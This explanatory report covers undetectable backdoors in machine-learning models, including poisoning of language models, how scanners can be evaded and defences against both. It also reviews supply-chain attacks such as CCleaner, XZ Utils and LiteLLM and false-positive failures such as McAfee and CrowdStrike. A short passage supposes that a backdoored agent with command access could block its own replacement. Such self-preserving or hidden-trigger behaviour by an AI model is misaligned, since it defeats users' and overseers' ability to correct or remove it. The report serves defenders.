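The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are chosen at random, and training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer can draw the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like the usual bell curve but contains a secret pattern, and otherwise follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Adding the key to x then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the model's answer.

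To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Quantum-resistant encryption relies on the same kind of problem. The other network uses random weights and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its proof relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, which here means detecting slight extra variation in data along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the measurements. Researchers believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

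To use the Fourier backdoor, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also note that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The backdoor therefore gives the dishonest trainer little advantage over an ordinary attacker.

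*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether backdoors in general models can be undetectable to a tester who sees the weights. Two papers from 2026 extend the proofs to more realistic networks, but both results hold only under certain conditions.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that lets its holder make two different inputs produce almost the same output. Their result covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers, whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and whose inputs are whole numbers, such as pixel values. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, a tester trying to tell whether a network has the backdoor can beat guessing by at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power. Most deployed networks do not meet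 these conditions, because their first layer is usually trained.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can backdoor a pre-trained image classifier in a way that even a checker with the original weights cannot efficiently distinguish from random noise. The proof compares each backdoored model with a clean copy that has noise added, so the checker could still see that someone had changed the weights. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing on the paper's models.

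| Proof | What the tester sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Weights and training data | One hidden layer | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
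| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the claim that outsiders cannot match the backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with noisy clean copies | Sparse PCA is hard |

### Defence without detecting the backdoor in advance

A checker who cannot tell whether a model is backdoored may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. The checker can, for example, examine each input as it arrives. This provides an extra clue, because the attacker has to include the trigger in the input to activate the backdoor.

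Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this approach as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest model on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
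4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can detect an input that triggers the backdoor by training replacement models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no affected input. Replacements trained on such samples learn the normal behaviour without the backdoor. The defender has many of them vote on the input and raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect. In the parcel example, the replacements would label a broken box with a green dot "damaged", while the suspect would label it "intact".

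This works if the model belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Defence is sometimes even easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. Their proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

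They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. A malicious publisher could use other methods, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. A bigger limitation for a vendor is that the positive results apply only to randomly chosen triggers, so they do not cover real attackers, who choose their own.

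The other approach is to clean the model's answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. To add 20 and 30 reliably, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for 20 + u and 30 − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each attempt takes three calls, so at least 55% of attempts succeed on average. The most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right, so the user doesn't need to know which sums the program gets wrong.

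The same idea works for a model whose output is nearly linear in its inputs. Suppose a model estimates shipping prices from ten measurements. To price one parcel, the defender runs the model on random imaginary parcels whose measurements lie on a straight line with the real ones, then extrapolates from their prices to the real parcel's. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Tampering with the model's price for that particular parcel has no effect, because the defender never runs the model on it.

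However, with ten measurements, the basic version guarantees a cleaned price within one euro of the true price only if the model's ordinary predictions are nearly always within half a cent of it. The researchers also have proofs for polynomial relationships and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They show that when the correct answers follow no pattern, cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. Nobody has shown that recognising damaged parcels or writing text fits any of the cases with a guarantee, so these proofs do not yet give a vendor a way to clean an ordinary downloaded model.

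Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers is simpler, and the 2022 paper proposed a version of this. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a trigger that still works.

### From the proofs to real models

The proofs in the 2022 paper show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient scanner can guarantee to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. They do not show that scanners would miss the backdoors attackers actually plant, and scanners have caught many of those researchers planted by poisoning. The paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under those assumptions is therefore too strong as a description of practice.

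How an attacker inserts a backdoor greatly affects whether a defender can find it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. These attackers can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for the model to learn from those examples. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn it too.

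Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the same result. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is encouraging about attackers who can only poison data, but a scan may still miss their backdoors. The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and usually has them only if somebody has already noticed an attack or provoked one in testing. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. It does not apply to a publisher who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

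The Fourier backdoor is fairly easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) made one with two ordinary Python libraries. The backdoored model's accuracy on unmodified inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key reversed 86.9% of the answers at first, and more than 99% after the researchers changed one setting. A random key reversed about half, as expected by chance. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

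Passing six tests is weak evidence that no test would work. The proof does not show this for a model this small either, because its guarantee concerns what happens as models grow, much as factoring is hard for large numbers but easy for small ones. Collins and colleagues used inputs of at most 128 numbers and did not show that this was large enough to be secure. They also did not test a checker who chooses each query based on earlier answers. A company that keeps its input logs might also catch the attacker by another method, because the same key would appear as the same change in many otherwise unrelated inputs.

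An attacker may not need cryptography to get past a particular scanner. Training a model against the scanner's own measure can be enough, as it was with Khilar's scanner. This is a more immediate concern for a vendor than the theorems. The vendor can make such an attack somewhat harder by keeping private which scanners it uses and how it configures them.

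## Backdoored software that passed as safe

Nobody has confirmed that a model backdoor harmed ordinary users, so the best evidence of what happens after a harmful component is approved comes from other software. Attackers have repeatedly put harmful code into programs that people had good reason to trust.

| Case | How far the harmful version spread | Known use by the attackers | What exposed it |
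|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | About 2.27 million installations | 40 PCs received a second program | Traffic to an unknown address; security companies |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Mostly test versions of Linux | None confirmed | Slower remote logins |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | More than 10 million devices | Advertising fraud | Probably the fraudulent traffic |
| eScan, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | The maker's monitoring; a security company |
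| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Linux test builds over six days | Theft of files and system information | PyTorch learned of it on the sixth day |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Four releases, the first online for 12 hours | Cryptocurrency mining | Busy processors; a mismatch with the source code |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | More than 119,000 downloads | Stolen data linked to 2,488 company domains | Computers running out of memory |
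| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | Tests of stolen cloud credentials | Security companies, within six minutes |

### CCleaner: 2.27 million installations, 40 targets

CCleaner is a Windows clean-up program from Piriform, which the antivirus maker Avast bought in July 2017. Somebody altered version 5.33 before its release on 15 August, adding code that contacted the attackers' server and could fetch further programs. According to Dark Reading's *Avast CCleaner Compromised Amid Rise in Supply Chain Threats*, the altered version came from CCleaner's own download server and had a valid digital signature issued to Piriform. A signature can reveal changes made after signing, but this code was added before signing, so checking the signature could not reveal it.

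The version stayed available until 12 September. SecurityWeek credits the discovery to the security company Morphisec, which alerted Avast that day. Cisco Talos, another security team, notified Avast a day later. According to SC Magazine, a Piriform executive said the company noticed the problem when an unknown address began receiving data.

The attackers sent a second program to 20 machines in eight organisations, as the logs on their server soon showed. Avast had at first believed that they never installed anything further. *Clarifying what happened and outlining our next steps in protecting CCleaner customers* explains that about 30% of CCleaner users also ran Avast's antivirus software, and that data from their computers showed no sign of a second program.

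Those logs covered only about three and a half days because the server's database had crashed. Investigators then found a backup. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that, in the fuller records, 1,646,536 PCs had contacted the server and 40 had received the second program. The records still have a 40-hour gap.

The attackers had targeted computers at technology and telecommunications companies. In a random sample of 40 CCleaner users, about 12 would have run Avast's antivirus software. Large companies probably used other products, so Avast had been looking at the wrong computers. The owner of a backdoored model could make the same mistake if the trigger appeared only in one customer's data.

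### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Goldberg Security Research describes how an attacker spent years earning the project's trust and the right to change its code, then planted a backdoor. The attacker hid the harmful part in files disguised as test data, not in the readable source code, and the build process extracted it. Linux distributions accepted the new versions because they came from the project's own maintainer.

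The backdoor could have let the attacker into servers through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it in March 2024 while investigating why OpenSSH had slowed down on a pre-release version of Debian Linux, according to Invicti's *The xz-utils backdoor*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* reports that the backdoor would otherwise have reached the latest versions of Debian and Red Hat within weeks.

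Some people received the backdoor, including Kali Linux users who updated between 26 and 29 March. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux were unaffected. Nobody has a reliable count of the affected machines or has confirmed a victim. If the backdoor had not slowed OpenSSH down, it might well have reached the main releases.

### BADBOX 2.0: devices infected before or during setup

The BADBOX 2.0 malware reached cheap streaming boxes, tablets and projectors. According to Android Central's *Google is taking the hackers to court*, some had it when they left the factory, and others picked it up from apps during setup. Buyers trusted the devices simply because they were new. Google had never certified them, so the attackers had no certification to defeat, and they ran the open-source version of Android, which lacks Google's security protections.

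Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports more than 10 million infected devices. The security company HUMAN had earlier estimated just over one million. According to Red Hot Cyber, investigators had cut 500,000 devices off from the criminals' servers by March 2025, but the FBI later warned that the network was growing again.

The criminals used the devices for large-scale advertising fraud. Such fraud earns more with more devices, so they had a use for almost any device they could infect, whereas the CCleaner attackers wanted only a few. It is unclear how many of the 10 million devices were used this way. Google credits its advertising traffic team with identifying the threat, which suggests that the fraud led to the network's discovery.

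### eScan: malware in an antivirus update

Attackers got into a regional update server for eScan, an antivirus program from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. They replaced a genuine file with malware, which customers' computers downloaded automatically during a period of about two hours on 20 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Top antivirus hacked to push out a malicious update*.

Researchers disagree about why eScan accepted the file. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) describes its signature as fake and invalid, which would mean eScan ran the file without a proper check. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Morphisec, which investigated first, says the attackers signed the malware with a compromised eScan certificate. An ordinary signature check would have stopped the attack if Kaspersky is right, but not if Morphisec is.

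Kaspersky detected infection attempts on hundreds of computers, mostly in South Asia. That count is a poor guide to the number of victims because it covers only computers Kaspersky could observe. The malware also checked for Kaspersky's products and did not proceed to its next stage if it found them. MicroWorld does not say how many customers use eScan, only that it has helped "millions", and nobody has published how many downloaded the file.

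MicroWorld says that its own monitoring detected the attack and that it isolated the affected servers within an hour, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*. Morphisec also reported the malware to the company.

Repairing the damage was harder than stopping the download. The malware blocked further updates and changed the date of the last update, so eScan looked up to date. MicroWorld could not rely on its normal update system to send a fix, and customers had to ask technical support for a repair tool.

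### PyTorch and Ultralytics

Attackers have also targeted packages that developers use to build AI systems. Most come from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, through an installer called `pip`.

In December 2022, the nightly test version of PyTorch needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and PyTorch explained that `pip` gave PyPI priority. Anyone who installed the nightly version for Linux with `pip` between 25 and 30 December got the wrong package, because `pip` did not check that it came from PyTorch's server.

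The harmful program ran only when the user's code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default. It sent system information and files to an outside server. According to Wiz (2022), its creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO11 image-recognition model, publishes a Python package that had 61 million downloads, according to HiddenLayer. On 4 December 2024, an attacker submitted two proposed code changes that exploited a flaw in the project's automated build. This let the attacker plant a cryptocurrency miner in the build's cache, which stores files for reuse, and the official release process then packaged and published the miner.

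The provenance records for this release correctly showed that the package came from the official process. In *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, Gooding (2024) reports that PyPI rejected Ultralytics' claim that the attack had bypassed provenance signing. The records also helped investigators rule out a stolen upload token for the first versions, which left only the source code and the build to search (PyPI, 2024).

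Users exposed the attack after some noticed that the published package did not match the code on GitHub and one reported 100% processor use, according to Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024). The first bad version stayed online for about 12 hours. The release meant to fix the problem was also infected, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, and stayed online for another hour.

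Two days later the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) notes that these bypassed the official process. Ultralytics had failed to replace stolen upload tokens.

### LiteLLM: two attacks in seven months

LiteLLM passes a program's requests to AI models from many companies. It often holds access keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target.

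The first attack, in March 2026, began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release process used to check for known software flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how attackers redirected Trivy's version labels on GitHub to a malicious release that stole credentials. Five days later, on 24 March, they uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

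The malware was discovered because it had a bug. It ran whenever Python started, and it started another copy of Python, which ran the malware again. One user's computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. His company, FutureSearch, was the first to report the malware to PyPI.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the infected versions. That many downloads in 40 minutes would require a rate of nearly 3,000 a minute, while people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute.

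At the normal rate, there would be about 258,000 installations in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version instead of a pinned one. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned versions and was unaffected.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 company domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's presence in the archive suggests that some of its data leaked, but not that attackers later entered its systems.

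LiteLLM then tightened its release process by signing container images and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Even so, on 21 October its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The company's first explanations of the attack were partly wrong. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the team had noticed the exposed key and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and later obtained two engineers' tokens.

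Earlier in the week of the 21 October release, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any engineer could trigger a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker met this two-person requirement by triggering the release with one engineer's stolen token and approving it with another's. The altered build took its code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen.

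Several security companies spotted the malware within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but it stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that. It had about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

At LiteLLM's usual rate of 23 million downloads a week, those 49,000 were about a fifth of the downloads expected in that time, compared with nearly half in March. The share may have fallen because more users pinned their versions after the first attack, but the two counts come from different sources, so the comparison is rough.

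### What would carry over to a model

A valid signature would not show that a model is free of backdoors, just as it did not for CCleaner. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the backdoored weights in good faith.

Such a model would also be harder to catch than the Ultralytics package, which users could compare with its public source code. The same comparison would have worked for LiteLLM in October, because the official source code was clean. Model weights have no readable source to compare them with. A checker could repeat the training, but this is expensive and rarely produces identical weights, and training on the same poisoned data would probably recreate the backdoor. Comparison is more useful for later steps such as compression, which a checker can repeat from a trusted original.

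Trusting an update channel is dangerous for models in much the same way as for other software. A program that always fetches the latest version of a model is as exposed as the LiteLLM users who always fetched the latest release. A bad model may be easier to replace than other malicious software, though. The eScan malware could block updates because it was running code, but a backdoor in the weights of the invented parcel model could not stop anyone from replacing the file. A backdoored agent with permission to run commands might be able to prevent its own replacement.

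Side effects are much less likely to expose a backdoor in a model's weights. The slow logins, busy processors and full memory all came from extra code, whereas a backdoor in the weights only changes the model's answer. If the model labels a damaged parcel "intact", that looks like an ordinary mistake. Malicious model files, however, run code, so side effects can expose them as they exposed these packages. A backdoored agent might also open a suspicious connection, but only after the trigger has activated the backdoor.

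This also limits the value of waiting to install new releases. PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to refuse packages less than, for example, three days old, to give others time to find malware. That would have kept out all the infected Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases, which were gone within a day. The same delay would not have stopped the CCleaner backdoor, which went undetected for four weeks. For models, a delay offers some protection against malicious files, but very little against a backdoor in the weights unless somebody scans the weights in the meantime.

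## Safe files blocked and faulty updates approved

A checker can do a great deal of damage without any attacker. McAfee's antivirus program in 2010 and Microsoft's in 2026 mistook safe parts of Windows for malware and removed them. In 2024, CrowdStrike's checking software approved a malformed file, which crashed millions of computers. Unlike eScan's updates in January 2026, which attackers had tampered with, these three companies' updates came unaltered from their own staff and passed their own checks.

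### McAfee's removal of a Windows file

Antivirus programs recognise known malware using a definition file, which the maker updates almost daily. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released definition file 5958, which added an entry for the virus W32/Wecorl.a. This virus attacks Windows system programs, so the entry had to distinguish infected system files from healthy ones. On Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the entry also matched the healthy version of `svchost.exe`, which runs many of Windows' background services.

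McAfee's VirusScan 8.7 quarantined `svchost.exe` and in some cases deleted it, according to IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*. Windows cannot start properly without this file, so the computers crashed and restarted repeatedly. Most also lost their network connection.

The error affected only computers with the "Scan Processes on Enable" option switched on. McAfee said the option was off by default. But Mike Davis of Centrality, a British network support firm, told IT World Canada that upgrading McAfee's central management software usually left it on, which may explain why so many companies were exposed.

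A McAfee spokesman said the update had "passed our quality testing" (Prince, *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, 2010). However, the tests had not covered Service Pack 3 in combination with VirusScan 8.7, according to a McAfee document quoted in *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (Dark Reading, 2010). McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment (AFP, *McAfee*, 2010). *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) gives a more detailed but second-hand explanation from a talk by a McAfee engineer. A colleague of the engineer had reportedly altered the test environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back.

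McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time. By 10:56 a.m. Pacific time, it had removed the file from its download servers for companies, according to a statement published by Krebs on Security (2010). It issued a corrected file the same day. According to Jason, the engineer admitted that McAfee had no quick way to withdraw a definition file, because it copied each one to many servers.

Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that already had it. Many companies used McAfee's central management software to send new definitions to all their machines as fast as possible, so that new viruses had little time to spread. Bruneau (2010) explained in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that the same software could not send the correction to the broken computers because they were off the network.

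### How many computers McAfee's error affected

McAfee never said how many computers were affected. It first said the error had affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts, but after customers objected it changed this to "a small percentage", according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. One customer reported that the error affected more than 400 of 850 users at a single site. Another said a company of 30,000 people had lost its network for a day.

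Some observers guessed that as many as 300,000 computers were affected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. That is exactly 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected, so the guess may come from applying McAfee's percentage to its user count. If so, it is unreliable, because McAfee's percentage referred to accounts, and one account can be a company with thousands of computers.

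Reports about individual organisations give a rough minimum of 77,000 affected computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* mentions 50,000 at one American multinational, and Dark Reading adds 17,000 at a Swedish telephone company and 10,000 in Swedish municipalities. All three figures are second-hand. A total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible but unconfirmed.

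The consequences went beyond office work. About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injuries, according to IOL's *Anti-virus program causes global havoc*. Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

### Repairing the McAfee computers by hand

McAfee published a repair tool the day after the faulty update. 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reproduces the company's instructions:

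1. Download the tool on a working computer and copy it to a portable drive.
2. Take the drive to each broken computer, start the computer in Safe Mode if necessary, and run the tool. It suppresses the false alarm, then restores `svchost.exe` from one of Windows' backup folders or from quarantine.
3. Restart the computer and install the corrected definitions.

USB drives also depended on `svchost.exe` (BetaNews, *One very false positive*), so some broken computers could not read the drive that held the repair. A few administrators managed to repair computers remotely. One told Bruneau that he had used a network startup script to copy McAfee's patch to computers that were still restarting. This worked only on those that still had `svchost.exe`.

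Estimates of the repair time ranged from about 30 minutes per computer (IEEE Spectrum) to about an hour (SC Magazine). If 300,000 computers needed repair, the work would have taken between 150,000 and 300,000 hours. Customers' own staff did most of it. McAfee offered to reimburse home users for reasonable repair costs, but Jason reports that business customers got a free year of an automated checking service. SecurityWeek reports that McAfee expected the incident to cost it one or two cents per share in the following quarter.

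### Defender's removal of two trusted certificates

Sixteen years later, Microsoft's antivirus program Defender also removed something Windows relied on, but most of the damage could be repaired automatically.

A root certificate identifies an organisation that a computer trusts to vouch for others. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it follows a chain of certificates from the website back to a root. Windows checks signed programs similarly. If the root is missing, valid websites and programs can appear untrustworthy.

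In spring 2026, a Defender update added a detection called `Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha` that matched two genuine root certificates from DigiCert, a company that issues certificates. Notebookcheck describes these certificates as present on virtually every Windows computer. Defender treated them as malware, and a log posted by Hussain (2026) in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected* shows it deleting both certificates' entries from the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

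In DigiCert's statement on the incident, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed its detection logic was at fault and that nobody had compromised the certificates. In a separate recent incident, attackers had broken into DigiCert's systems and obtained certificates for signing software, some of which they used to sign malware. Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* suggests that this break-in may explain why security companies were looking closely at DigiCert certificates. The stolen certificates did not include the two roots that Defender removed.

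Sources disagree about how long the fault lasted:

| Source | Start | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Airlock Digital | 3 May, versions 1.449.424 and 1.449.425 | 1.449.430 |
| Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* | An update on 30 April | Not given |
| Patch Day Alert's *Cerdigent was a false positive* | 30 April, version 1.449.424.0 | Not given |
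| PiunikaWeb (2026) | Around 3 May | 1.449.430.0 or 1.449.431.0 |

PiunikaWeb reported the fix at 17:46 UTC on 3 May, so the faulty detection circulated for less than a day if Airlock Digital is right, or about three days if it began on 30 April. The shorter period seems more likely, because Microsoft normally releases several versions a day and the faulty and repaired versions were only a few version numbers apart.

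The number of computers from which Defender removed the certificates is unknown. Nearly every Windows computer had them, but some used other antivirus programs, and others may have skipped the faulty versions.

For most users, an ordinary Defender update fixed the problem by restoring the certificates from quarantine. Windows can also download trusted roots again by itself. Patch Day Alert advised administrators to check whether the certificates had returned, which was sensible because the false alarm could stop while the certificates were still missing.

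When Hussain asked about the deletions on Microsoft's own support site, an AI system there also got it wrong. It replied 19 seconds later that Defender was behaving as expected and had removed "malicious certificate changes". Five people marked this answer as helpful. The first correct answer came 44 minutes after the question, from a user who had compared the certificate's fingerprint with the one on DigiCert's website.

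A checker can follow up an alarm about a copy of a well-known model in the same way, by comparing the copy's hash with the original developer's.

### CrowdStrike's approval of a malformed file

In CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024, the company's software had approved a malformed file as valid. This is a different error from mistaking a safe file for malware, though the failure is often grouped with false positives like these.

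The file contained rules for spotting suspicious behaviour on Windows computers. CrowdStrike sends out such rules separately from its main program, so that it can respond to new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file caused a crash:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
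2. In testing and in the first rules CrowdStrike released, the 21st field contained a *wildcard*, which matches anything. The program had no need to look up the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike created two more rules. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the definition. It assumed that customers' computers would supply 21 values, and it passed the file.
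5. On those computers, the program looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read whatever lay in memory beyond the end of the list, treated this as the address of some data, and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Step 5 is an *out-of-bounds read*. In an ordinary program, this error would probably have crashed only that program. But CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer. The software also loads early when Windows starts, to watch for malware from the beginning, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

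The Content Validator wrongly approved the file because it compared it with a description of the program instead of the program itself. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases on the new rule type, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. It had also run a stress test, but not with the rule that later caused the crash. Loading the final file on even one ordinary Windows computer would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of activity that the rules covered.

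Microsoft's certification programme had not helped either, because it tests each new version of CrowdStrike's Windows program with the rule files that exist at the time, not those CrowdStrike sends out later. Model files are also data that a separate program reads, so approving the loading software does not establish that it can handle every future model. This is another reason to test the exact file and software version that customers will use.

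CrowdStrike's preliminary review, published in July 2024, says that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. If they all received it during those 78 minutes, it reached an average of about 109,000 devices a minute.

Some computers downloaded the corrected file during a restart, before they could crash again. On the rest, someone had to start the computer in Safe Mode or a recovery environment and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they often needed a recovery key first. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to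 week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

### Errors made by learned filters

None of these three failures is known to have come from machine learning. McAfee's definition was too broad, and CrowdStrike says its rules are separate from the AI models in its software. Microsoft blamed Defender's detection logic, and Notebookcheck reports that the detection matched the certificates' hashes, which suggests a fixed rule rather than a machine-learning model.

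Microsoft has blamed machine-learning models for errors in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. In April 2025, a model that looks for risky messages began marking genuine emails from Adobe as spam. Microsoft said the model made the error because the emails resembled spam, according to a notice quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*. Organisations also received alerts that someone had clicked a potentially malicious link, when the link led to Adobe. The problem lasted about 50 hours, from 22 to 24 April, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

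About a week later, Exchange Online began quarantining genuine messages from Gmail accounts. Hiroshima University's public log listed the fault on 1 May, in *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-01 09:15)* (2025), and recorded the service as restored on 2 May, in *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025). According to Digitpatrox, Microsoft fixed the problem by returning to the previous version of the model, then monitored the service to confirm the fix. Microsoft did not say how many customers were affected in either case.

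Going back to an earlier version is particularly useful when a learned filter makes a mistake. An engineer can delete one bad entry from a list of virus definitions, but a learned model usually has no single entry to delete. Retraining takes time and may introduce new mistakes. In an emergency, the earlier model is often preferable because its faults are already known.

A third case shows why a rollback may not be enough. From 5 February 2026, Exchange Online marked links in genuine emails as phishing and quarantined the messages. Microsoft blamed "ever-evolving criteria" for identifying suspicious emails, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. That phrase could describe a learned model, hand-written rules or both. On 10 February Microsoft disclosed a separate fault in the process for unblocking links, which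 it had to fix before it could release the messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that some people were still waiting for their messages the next day.

Learned detectors can also let malware through. In 2019, researchers showed that an antivirus product from Cylance, which relied on a learned model, rated some known malware as safe after they added harmless text to the file. This was a demonstration, not a known attack. The added text made the file more closely resemble the safe programs the model had learned to recognise, without changing what the malware did.

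The Adobe and Cylance errors probably had a similar cause. A learned detector judges by resemblance, so it can block a legitimate message that looks like spam and approve malware that looks like a harmless program. An attacker can keep changing a file or message until the detector approves it, whereas a legitimate sender may not know that a message was blocked.

### Reach, speed, privilege and reversal

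The damage from these errors depended on how many computers the update reached, how quickly it arrived, how hard it was to undo, and what the checking software had permission to do.

| Case | Reach | Time to withdrawal or repair | What the software could do | How users recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
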